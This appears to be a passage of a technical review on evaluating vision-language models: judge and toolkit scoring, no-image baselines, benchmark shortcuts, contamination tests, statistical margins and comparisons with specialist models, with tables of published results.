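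Judges that are given the image are also unreliable in some cases. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports that they are least reliable when they score a single answer without a reference, better with a reference, and best when they compare two answers. Short-answer grading provides a reference, and the judges' preference for longer answers, described under captioning, has less effect when answers are short.

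### Questions from an online forum, scored by ability

Forum questions often need answers too long for the VQAv2 rule. Liu, Chen and Gurari (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-4V and Gemini in Online VQA*, tested both models on 1,903 questions posted with an image on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They sampled up to 20 questions from each of 106 topics, from physics to woodworking. The prompt contained only the image, the question and the text of the post.

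The ground truth was the reply that the asker had marked as accepted. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with that reply and scored it 0 for wrong, 1 for partially correct or 2 for correct. The researchers then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. GPT-4V averaged 0.53 and Gemini 0.42. Because these averages include partial credit, they are not the share of answers that were correct.

The researchers also broke the scores down by the abilities each question required, such as recognising objects, reading text or understanding the scene. They defined seven abilities and used GPT-4V to label each question with the ones it needed. A question could have several labels, and object recognition often appeared with "feature extraction", meaning details such as colour, texture and size. GPT-4V did best on questions that needed none of the abilities and worst on feature extraction. Gemini did best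 on scene understanding.

The breakdown by ability is weaker evidence than the overall scores. GPT-4V labelled the questions it was then tested on, and the paper describes no human check of the labels. If GPT-4V misread an image, it could both give a wrong answer and assign the wrong ability. The groups also differ in topic and difficulty, so a low score on feature extraction doesn't show that poor feature extraction caused the errors. Many of those questions may have asked for a rare plant or an obscure Lego part, and questions that asked the models to identify something were the hardest for both models.

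MMBench avoids part of this problem because its volunteers collected questions for one ability at a time, with at least 125 questions per ability. A question can still require other abilities, but its label doesn't depend on the model being tested.

### What evaluation toolkits fix

Most researchers now use a toolkit instead of writing their own evaluation code. The two best-known toolkits, VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval, load the dataset, build the prompts, run the model and compute the scores.

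Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *LMMs-Eval* that developers scored multiple-choice questions in different ways. Some computed the probability of each option and counted the most probable one as the model's answer, while others required the model to write the correct letter. If a model gives the correct option the highest probability but replies with a sentence, only the first method marks it correct. The researchers think that no method is best, but that a comparison has to use the same one throughout. Their toolkit records the settings and every reply so that others can check how the scores were produced.

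Even a shared procedure can fail for one model. In the paper's results, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1.7% on RealWorldQA, a test that uses everyday photographs, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 55.8%. Qwen-VL-Chat scored far higher than LLaVA on questions about charts and documents, so it could evidently read images. The paper doesn't explain the result, but the most likely cause is that the model's replies didn't match the expected format.

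The VLMEvalKit toolkit supports more than 450 models and 330 benchmarks. It provides a prompt for each dataset, but a model's developer can replace it with a custom one for particular datasets (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024). Two models in the same table may therefore have received different prompts. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, the toolkit tries exact matching first and can then pass the reply to a language model. Users can also choose to rotate the answer options.

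These options can change a score greatly. *Learning to Look* (2026) ran a model on MMMU through VLMEvalKit without a judge, and the default extraction gave it 8.9%. Applying better rules to the same saved replies, such as looking for the last explicit statement of an answer or an option letter in bold, raised the score to 55.1%. The first score should have been a warning, since guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%. The default rules had mostly failed to find the answer after a long chain of reasoning.

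Such large effects may be limited to a few models. Degtiarev and colleagues replaced the judge with exact matching in their VLMEvalKit results, and none of their conclusions changed. Every difference between the two scoring methods came from one model whose free-form answers the matching program couldn't parse.

Reproducing a score requires knowing how answers were extracted as well as which toolkit was used. *Learning to Look* used its own extraction rules, and *VISTA-Bench* ran VLMEvalKit with a separate GPT-based extractor. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025) adapted the extraction to each model's format but took its baseline scores from VLMEvalKit's public leaderboard. Adapting the extraction can be fairer to each model, but part of any reported improvement over those baselines could come from better extraction.

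### Which tests are still in use

VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA (which asks about text in photographs) have largely disappeared from the main comparisons, and none is among the eight benchmarks on VLMEvalKit's core leaderboard. Newer tests such as SpatialChain still use questions from GQA. GPT-4o's corrected 88% on VQAv2 doesn't show that it beats people, who scored 83.3% on the first version, because people's answers had to match each other's exact words.

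The older datasets are also poor tests of zero-shot ability. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's training data included the training sets of VQAv2 and GQA, and that 46% of the VQAv2 validation images overlapped with images in that data.

The newer benchmarks mostly use multiple choice or a judge, such as GPT-4, which grades the answers on MM-Vet. MMStar was designed to reduce the effect of contamination. The table shows results from the VLMEvalKit leaderboard in September 2025.

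| Model | MMBench | MMStar | MMMU | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 87.7 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| SenseNova-V6.5-Pro | 87.3 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| BlueLM-2.6-3B | 86.4 | 80.1 | 62.4 | 78.5 |

MMBench hardly separates these models any more. BlueLM, with only 3 billion parameters, scores within 0.2 points of GPT-5 on MMBench but 19 points behind it on MMMU. Researchers still report results on these benchmarks for new methods. In November 2026, *Learning from Another Angle* used MMStar, MM-Vet and MMBench with rotated options, and *Learning to Look* used MMStar, MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro.

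Duan and colleagues also test models on questions they keep private to prevent contamination. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an average of 66.6, followed by the open model Qwen3.5-397B with 65.4. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 55.2 and GPT-5.4 averaged 51.6. All four models have since had successors. Spatial understanding was the weakest area for every model in the top ten, with a best score of 42.0.

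## Questions answered without the image

Even when the scoring is right, a model can answer correctly without using the picture. If the question about the desk photograph is "What animal is asleep on the desk?", a model that receives no photograph will probably say "a cat", because few other animals sleep on desks. To find out how often this happens, testers measure a no-image baseline. They ask the same questions with the image withheld or blank and score the replies as usual.

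A question's wording can give the answer away, or one answer can be more common than the rest. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test about videos of rooms, have the answer "2". A multiple-choice question may have implausible wrong options. World knowledge is often enough to answer a question about the height of a refrigerator, since refrigerators don't vary much. A model may also have seen the test question and its answer during training.

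VQAv2 was an early attempt to keep models from scoring well by guessing common answers. It pairs each question with two images that call for different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can't be fully right on both. But the usual VQAv2 score treats the two images as separate items, so such a model still gets credit if it guesses one correctly.

### The Mirage study

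In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) withheld the images from four leading models of the time: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three specialist ones covering radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and medical exams (MedXpertQA-MM). They kept the prompts from the normal test, which instructed the model to answer from the image and, for multiple-choice questions, to choose exactly one option. The prompts did not mention that the image was missing.

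For each model and benchmark, the researchers calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The researchers tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks. On all three, it was less accurate when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. Their explanation is that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were present, but not when it is told to guess. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, and they made this comparison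 with only one model. Either way, a no-image baseline that tells the model to guess may understate how much the text reveals about the answers.

The researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 public training questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test on chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. A great many ReXVQA answers must therefore be predictable from the text alone. But this wasn't a zero-shot comparison, because the small model had been trained on questions of the same kind, so its score measures how well the text predicts the answers after that training.

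### What the ratio measures

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test with the images and 42% without them. Its mirage score is 42/60 = 70%. But guessing alone would give 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with the images and 17 without them. It keeps 17/35 = 49% of its above-chance accuracy when the images are removed.

The distortion is larger on yes-or-no questions, the only kind this study used from VQA-RAD. A model that learns nothing from the text scores about 50% without the image. If it scores 70% with the image, the ratio of the two scores is 71%, even though all of its improvement over guessing came from the image.

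Asadi and colleagues published how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, so the correction is easy to make for MMMU-Pro, which had four options per question in their tests.

| Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

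These no-image scores are still high for a test whose makers started by removing questions that text-only models could answer. But the best model in the table also depends most on the images for its accuracy.

The same counts contradict one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model on every benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32.1%. With images it scored 68.8%, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the score without images was 37.9% and the gain was 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but in that case the result varies enough between runs to affect the claim.

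A high no-image score means that many of the benchmark's questions don't require the image, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence of good vision. But a high no-image score doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have gained 36 points on MMMU-Pro without using them.

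The study measures how models behave when an image is missing. The researchers sent 200 questions about nonexistent pictures, such as a request to read a licence plate. On average, the models described the missing picture with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas plate number. This is a serious fault for anyone whose upload fails without warning, but it doesn't show how a model gets its answers when the image is there. Testing that requires changing the image and checking whether the answer changes with it, as in the image-swap test described under relations.

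Results are harder to interpret when only part of the image is removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered two models' accuracy on POPE, the yes-or-no test for invented objects, by only about 3%. The paper presents this as a sign that the test doesn't need vision. But an object such as a chair usually covers many patches of a picture, and the image encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining quarter of the tokens may be enough to detect it. Only a run with no image tokens could show whether the test needs vision.

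### Why one benchmark fell almost to zero

Singla, Garg and colleagues (June 2026) got a very different result in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* When they withheld the images from six open models, accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. They had taken 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and kept the original question for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions per image, three based on the original question or on simpler sub-questions and one based on the image alone. Because the images stay the same, any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the questions.

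| Model | Original question, with image | Original, without | Written from the image, with image | Written from the image, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
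| Llama 3.2 11B | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |

The answer format is a more likely reason for the drop than the careful rewording of the questions. The models replied in free text, and a judge model decided whether each reply matched the correct answer. Without options to choose from, a guess is rarely right, and a reply that there is no image counts as wrong. The rewording can explain a few points at most, because scores on the original questions also fell to between 5% and 9%.

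The models also differ from those in the Mirage study. Singla and colleagues tested only small open models without images, and these store less knowledge than GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro. They left out the proprietary models partly because of the cost, so nobody knows whether those would also have fallen below 10%.

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language, each tied to a picture. It allows a cleaner test of question format because the same models answered several kinds of question. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the image, then without it.

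| Model | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.9%, 29.1% | 83.9%, 54.2% | 64.5%, 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5%, 24.0% | 78.7%, 52.2% | 56.6%, 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3%, 4.4% | 80.5%, 48.3% | 54.9%, 1.0% |

Without the picture, all three models are close to chance on yes-or-no questions and score low on open ones. The researchers scored the multiple-choice questions with rotated options, so guessing would score only about 0.4%. Qwen's 29.1% therefore comes almost entirely from knowledge and from clues in the text, even though the researchers had rewritten or removed questions that models could answer without the picture. Claude's much lower scores may mean that it declined to answer more often, which is hard to distinguish from not knowing.

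The researchers also tested the models with the picture and the options but no question. GPT-5.4 still chose correctly 47.7% of the time and Qwen 56.0%. If the options for the desk photograph are "cat", "horse", "parrot" and "goldfish", a model can pick the right one without knowing the question, because only one of these is in the picture. A no-image baseline can't reveal this weakness, since the model needs the image to exploit it.

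### How much the image adds

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared ten datasets in October 2026. Five models answered 4,751 questions with and without the images: the open models Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout, and the closed models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives their average accuracy on eight of the datasets, counting only questions with a usable reply in both conditions.

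| Dataset | Main format | Without image | With image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | Open | 12% | 89% | 77 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | Open | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| InfographicVQA | Open | 34% | 88% | 54 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | Yes or no, and open | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | Multiple choice | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| MMMU-Pro (college exams) | Multiple choice | 6% | 10% | 4 |
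| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | Multiple choice | 41% | 43% | 1 |

How well models can answer without the image varies widely between datasets. DocVQA is hard without it because its questions ask for details such as the total on an invoice, which a model can't guess. On ReXVQA, where the small text-only model did well, these models reached 61% without seeing an X-ray, far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

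The small gains at the bottom are less reliable. An MMMU-Pro score of 10% with the image is well below guessing, while GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% in the Mirage study. Ahmed and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens (512 for Gemini), which cut off long answers. The limit may also have affected MedXpertQA-MM, where the image added 1 point. In the Mirage study, the image added 40 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which could reason at length. A small gain can therefore mean that the questions don't need the image, or that the models couldn't use it under the test conditions.

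Without images, 79% of GPT-5.5's replies were empty, so its contribution to the averages comes from only 805 questions, which may not be typical.

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,116 questions they wrote about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images. They had removed or revised the questions that text alone could answer. The last column shows how often a model declined to answer because the image was missing.

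| Model | With image | Without image | Declined, image missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 25.3% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

Without the images, accuracy falls by 34 points for GPT-6 Astra and 24 points for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra's larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that it relies more on the images, because it declined to answer almost half the questions and each of those counted as wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore partly measures how willing a model is to guess. On the questions it answered, Astra was right about 38% of the time, compared with about 32% for Gemini. Astra may have answered only the questions it found easy, so this doesn't show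 that it guesses better. Declining is the better behaviour here, but it makes the no-image score a poor estimate of how much the text alone reveals about the answers.

Intern-S1 Pro keeps 96% of its accuracy without the images, the highest ratio in the table. The ratio is high because the model gets very little out of the images, not because it is unusually good at guessing.

Models' scores tend to be closer together without the image than with it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which has 960 items, accuracy ranged from 49% to 60% without the image and from 57% to 94% with it. Models that couldn't run without an image received a plain grey one.

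### Training on the test set

A no-image baseline measures what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn to answer from the test writers' habits. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest that benchmark designers train a text-only model on their own test before releasing it.

The method is cross-validation. The designer splits the test at random into five parts, trains the text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. If the model does better than it did before training, it must have learned something from the other questions that helps it answer the held-out ones. For VSI-Bench, the procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU.

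Qwen2-7B's score on a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives to the right option, and its score on a numerical question depends on how close its answer is to the correct one. GPT-4o's column shows ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions without images, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the other columns.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | After training on the other parts | Gain | GPT-4o, no images |
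|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | not reported |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with large gains, build their questions from templates, and some of the answers follow obvious patterns. When a CV-Bench question asks whether a book or another object is closer to the camera, the book is closer in 60 of 64 cases. In the 42 such questions about a bookcase, the bookcase is never the closer object. The gain on VSI-Bench is almost unchanged, at 17.0 points, when all questions about the same room are kept in the same part of the data, so it doesn't come mainly from leaked details of individual rooms. The CV-Bench gain is less stable, ranging from about 13 to 18 points between runs.

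On MMMU, by contrast, training on the other questions hardly helps, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Refusals counted as wrong, so the share it could answer may be higher. Most of the correct answers probably come from general knowledge of the subjects, but some could come from memorised test questions, and this method can't distinguish the two.

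The text-only model gained 17.9 points after seeing the answers to four fifths of the test, which a model under test normally hasn't seen, so the gain doesn't measure how inflated zero-shot scores on VSI-Bench are. The patterns become a problem when a developer trains on questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms, and its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the 20.4-point gain would probably conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

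### Removing, rewriting, pairing or reporting

Asadi and colleagues' remedy is to remove every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. When they compared three models, this left 428 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, about a quarter.

A lucky guess is enough to remove a question under this rule. Three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58% of a sound test. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, whereas guessing alone would have flagged 70%. It flagged 86% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with 97% for guessing. The rule can therefore remove most of a test without providing much evidence about its shortcuts.

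Removing the questions that models answered correctly without the image distorts the scores on the remaining ones. On the reduced MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% on the full test and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The remaining questions are all ones that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so it is wrong again whenever it repeats its earlier answer. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the new leads are small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 8 points behind GPT-5.1 to 1.1 points ahead, a lead of about five questions. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against reading the new scores as absolute measurements.

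Removing questions works better when it targets a known pattern and the designer compares it with random removal. Brown and colleagues cut 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters, for example by dropping objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. For the LLaVA-Video model they had trained on similar questions, the gap between scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. Without that training, the gap grew only from 10.8 to 11.0, so this filtering does little for a zero-shot test. The filters also changed what the test covers by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

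On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random. That makes sense if the models are relying on knowledge, because the problem would then not be limited to a small group of faulty questions. Newer models will also know more than the models a designer used to filter the questions.

Rewriting questions keeps their subject matter but can introduce mistakes. When Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions from the image alone, human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers, compared with 12% to 22% when it rewrote existing questions. The new questions were also harder, so a lower score with the image may reflect more difficult reasoning as well as a lack of clues.

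Paired images offer the best protection if the model gets credit only when it answers correctly for both, as in Winoground. A model that ignores the image then always fails, regardless of what it knows or how common one of the answers is. The designer doesn't have to find the shortcuts first, and stronger language models don't weaken the test. However, every question needs a second suitable image, which is much easier to find for everyday scenes than for rare diseases.

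Existing benchmarks mostly lack such pairs, so the practical choice is to report the no-image baseline next to the normal score. This requires one extra run and removes nothing from the benchmark. Readers also need the chance level, the exact prompt and the share of replies in which the model declined to answer, because each of these can change the baseline by many points. Subtracting the baseline from the normal score gives a cautious estimate of how much the image helped. If a model knows that refrigerators are usually about 1.7 metres tall and also measures the one in the picture correctly, the difference between the scores doesn't include the picture's contribution.

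## When a comparison with a specialist model is fair

A score that clearly depends on the image may still be a poor basis for comparing a general model with a specialist. The specialist has usually been trained on the benchmark's training images. The general model may have been too, but its developer rarely says whether it was.

### What each system learned from

A specialist trained on a benchmark's training split also learns the annotators' habits, such as how tightly they draw boxes and, on ImageNet, some of their labelling mistakes. A general model has to infer these habits from the prompt. Comparing the two is therefore more useful for deciding whether to collect labels and train a specialist than for judging which system has better visual ability.

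Tests by Di and colleagues show how much training data can matter. The segmentation system Qwen3-VL-SAMTok, which had trained on RefCOCO and its two variants, scores 77.7 on one of those variants, RefCOCO+, against 60.9 for the image generator Nano Banana Pro. On ReasonSeg, which uses indirect requests, it scores less than half as much as Nano Banana Pro. ReasonSeg also uses harder language, so training doesn't explain the whole reversal, but a reader who saw only one of these results would draw the wrong general conclusion.

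Qwen-Edit-2511, a general model whose tuning data included depth examples, beats the specialist models at depth estimation on the KITTI and DIODE datasets. Its average error on DIODE is 17.1%, against 18.5% for the best specialist. The specialists are ahead on two other datasets. GPT-Image-2 and the two Nano Banana models, whose training data is secret, have errors of 30% to 35% on DIODE.

Qwen-Edit and depth specialists have both been trained to estimate depth, so comparing them is fair for deciding which to use. But because of that training, Qwen-Edit's result isn't evidence that learning to generate images teaches a model about depth. Di and colleagues note that they can't rule out similar training for the closed generators.

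### Testing for contamination

Contamination is a narrower problem, in which the test images, questions or answers are in the training data. If the training data is public, researchers can search it. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) checked three public training sets for material from three benchmarks (SEED-Bench, MMBench and MME). The highest match rates were 84.46% for a benchmark's images and 33.13% for image-text pairs. The matches between pairs are more worrying, because seeing a photograph with an unrelated caption doesn't teach a model the answer to a question about it.

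For closed models, one option is to test on images published after the model. The EPFL researchers did this in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, using photographs that appeared on Flickr and Unsplash after the tested versions launched. They conclude that the models generalise well and report no evidence of a contamination problem. However, they show only example outputs for detection, segmentation and depth, without scores. The examples make it unlikely that the models fail completely on new photographs, but they can't reveal a drop of five points.

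A proper test for memorisation would need ground truth for the new photographs and some way to tell whether they are harder than the old ones. GPT-4o scores 5.6 points lower on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs that has been public since 2019, than on ImageNet. The specialist Model Soups scores 6.7 points lower, so GPT-4o's lower score is probably due to harder photographs rather than memorisation.

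Another option is to alter the test items, since a model that has memorized the originals should do worse on the altered versions. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the answer options of multiple-choice questions. For captions, it deletes key words and has the model fill them in, then repeats this with the caption translated into Chinese and back.

The method was checked by adding 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to the training data of LLaVA-1.5. The model's score rose from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%, depending on where in the training data the questions were. Shuffling the answer options then lowered that score by 2.1 to 3.4 points, but didn't change the score of the model trained without those questions. The drop that revealed the leak was therefore about a third of the gain the leak had produced.

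Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change the picture in a question so that a different option becomes correct. A model that has memorised the old answer will then be wrong. For a question about a speed limit, for example, they replace the sign with one showing a different number. GPT-4o describes the picture that the new answer requires, and an image generator draws it while keeping the original outlines. People then remove unclear results, leaving 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA.

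The table shows accuracy on MMStar for clean models and for copies that the researchers deliberately trained on the test.

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, after three passes over the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, after three passes over the test | 50.7% | 37.0% |

Older detection methods often missed these copies. One method looks for a rise in accuracy when the images are removed, but the contaminated LLaVA-1.5 scored 8.7% without images, lower than the clean version's 19.4%.

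The new method can miss mild contamination, because it flags a model only if the altered images lower its score. The altered questions are easier, and a clean LLaVA-1.5 gains 31.5 points on them. A slightly contaminated model could lose most of that gain and still pass. When Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into a training set of 665,000 examples and made one training pass over it, accuracy on the original questions didn't rise. The altered images lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, or eight questions, which is too few to be convincing. The method also works only if the answer depends on the image, and neither study tests boxes or masks.

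### Why new images don't rule out task exposure

A model's training data may include millions of examples of the task being tested, even if it contains none of the test images. Qwen-Edit would presumably estimate depth just as well in a photograph taken after its training, because its ability doesn't depend on particular images.

Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set instead of its test set. Its test score rose from 61.4% to 64.3%, but shuffling the answer options lowered it by only 0.5 points. The model had improved at this kind of question without memorising the test, so checking for contamination by shuffling the options detected almost nothing.

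Testing on unusual material, such as comics, helps somewhat because training masks for it are probably rare, but only the developer can confirm that.

### How precise a score on 500 images is

Di and colleagues and the EPFL researchers often test only 100 to 500 images per task. If a model has accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

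The 95% margin of error is plus or minus 3.5 points for an accuracy of 80% on 500 images, and 9.8 points for 50% on 100 images. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. If two models each score about 80% on different sets of 500 images, the margin for the difference between their scores is about 5 points.

Testing both models on the same images is more precise, because a hard sample lowers both scores. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of images that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. Then

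difference = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 images right and model B gets 385, with 25 images that only A gets right and 10 that only B gets right. A leads by 3 points and the margin of error is 2.3 points, so A is probably better. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 500 images, the margin would be 5.1 points, and the same lead would be weak evidence that A is better.

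This calculation weakens one of the published signs of contamination. On 1,000 COCO captions, GPT-4o filled in the missing words correctly 58.1% of the time with the original wording and 54.4% with the altered wording. Song and colleagues class this drop as partial leakage. GPT-4o was right only with the original wording on 231 captions, so it was right only with the altered wording on 194. The drop is 3.7 points and the margin is 4.0, so chance could explain it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions is 5.3 points with a margin of 2.2, so it is probably real, although a model can be sensitive to the order of options without having memorised them.

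Comparing scores from different samples can reverse a ranking. The EPFL researchers ran the expensive reasoning model o1 on only 50 segmentation images, where its mean IoU was 40.2. GPT-4o scored 35.7 on the same images, so o1 was, if anything, ahead. Comparing o1's score with GPT-4o's 44.9 on 500 images would put GPT-4o ahead instead.

A paired calculation needs the results for each image, which few papers publish. Without them, a reader can use the margin for separate samples, which is usually too wide and therefore cautious. For mean IoU or average precision, which don't count right and wrong answers, researchers can resample the test images many times and measure how much the difference varies. None of these margins covers errors from bad labels or an unlucky prompt.

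### Prompts, decoders and versions

A general model's score can depend heavily on the prompt, while a specialist usually needs none. For each model and task, the EPFL researchers tried several prompts on a small validation set and used the best one for the test, which estimates what a model can do after some effort by the tester. Di and colleagues gave every generator the same prompt, which estimates what a model does under fixed conditions. For both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, changing only the wording could turn the up-down correlation for surfaces from clearly negative to clearly positive.

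Choosing the best prompt on the test images inflates the score. Suppose five prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and their results on 100 images vary independently. The best of the five will score about 75% on average, just by luck. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same images. Specialist models' scores can be inflated in a similar way if their developers choose between versions by benchmark score.

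Evaluators also have to choose the output mapping. Di and colleagues compared eight programs for counting the red dots that image generators had painted, using 100 images and three generators. The average counting error was 72.5 with the worst program and 5.1 with the best, so a careless choice would have made capable generators look incapable. They then tuned the best program's settings on half the images and checked them on the other half, where the error fell from 5.09 to 4.74. They rejected settings that would have lowered it to 4.61 because the values were extreme and might not work on other images.

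Closed models can also change while keeping their name. The EPFL researchers tested version 001 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Song and colleagues tested version 002. "GPT-4o" is just as ambiguous. The EPFL study used the August 2024 version, which scored 59.1 at grouping through the prompt chain. A later version that could generate images scored 28.1 by painting the object red.

A developer can change how its service resizes images, which requests it refuses or how long the model reasons by default. Once the developer withdraws a version, nobody can repeat the test, whereas a specialist model with published weights will give practically the same output years later. Before adding a new model to an old table, a tester should at least rerun one of the old models on some of the same images to see whether its scores have changed.

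### Accuracy, robustness, range and cost

Even with matched training data and enough images, the better choice depends on what a user needs. Specialists mostly lead on familiar kinds of photographs, while the best generators did much better on comics. A general model also covers several tasks through one interface, but this helps only if it completes them. Flux.2-dev, for example, produced no usable output for depth or counting, and an average over only the tasks it completed would hide that.

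The largest differences are in speed. Di and colleagues used one NVIDIA H800 graphics processor to run the systems whose weights they had, one image at a time.

| Task | System | Images per minute | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Depth Anything V2 | 828 | 3.5 GB |
| Depth | Marigold | 226 | 10 GB |
| Depth | Lotus-2 | 25 | 34 GB |
| Depth | Qwen-Edit-2511 | 1.5 | 62 GB |
| Segmentation | Qwen3-VL-SAMTok | 54 | 19 GB |
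| Segmentation | SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL, 8B | 2.6 | 29 GB |
| Segmentation | Qwen-Edit-2511 | 1.5 | 61 GB |
| Counting | CountGD++ | 471 | 4.1 GB |

At these speeds, a million photographs would take Depth Anything V2 about 20 hours and Qwen-Edit about 15 months. For 50 photographs the difference hardly matters, and a general model may save someone the work of finding or training a specialist one.

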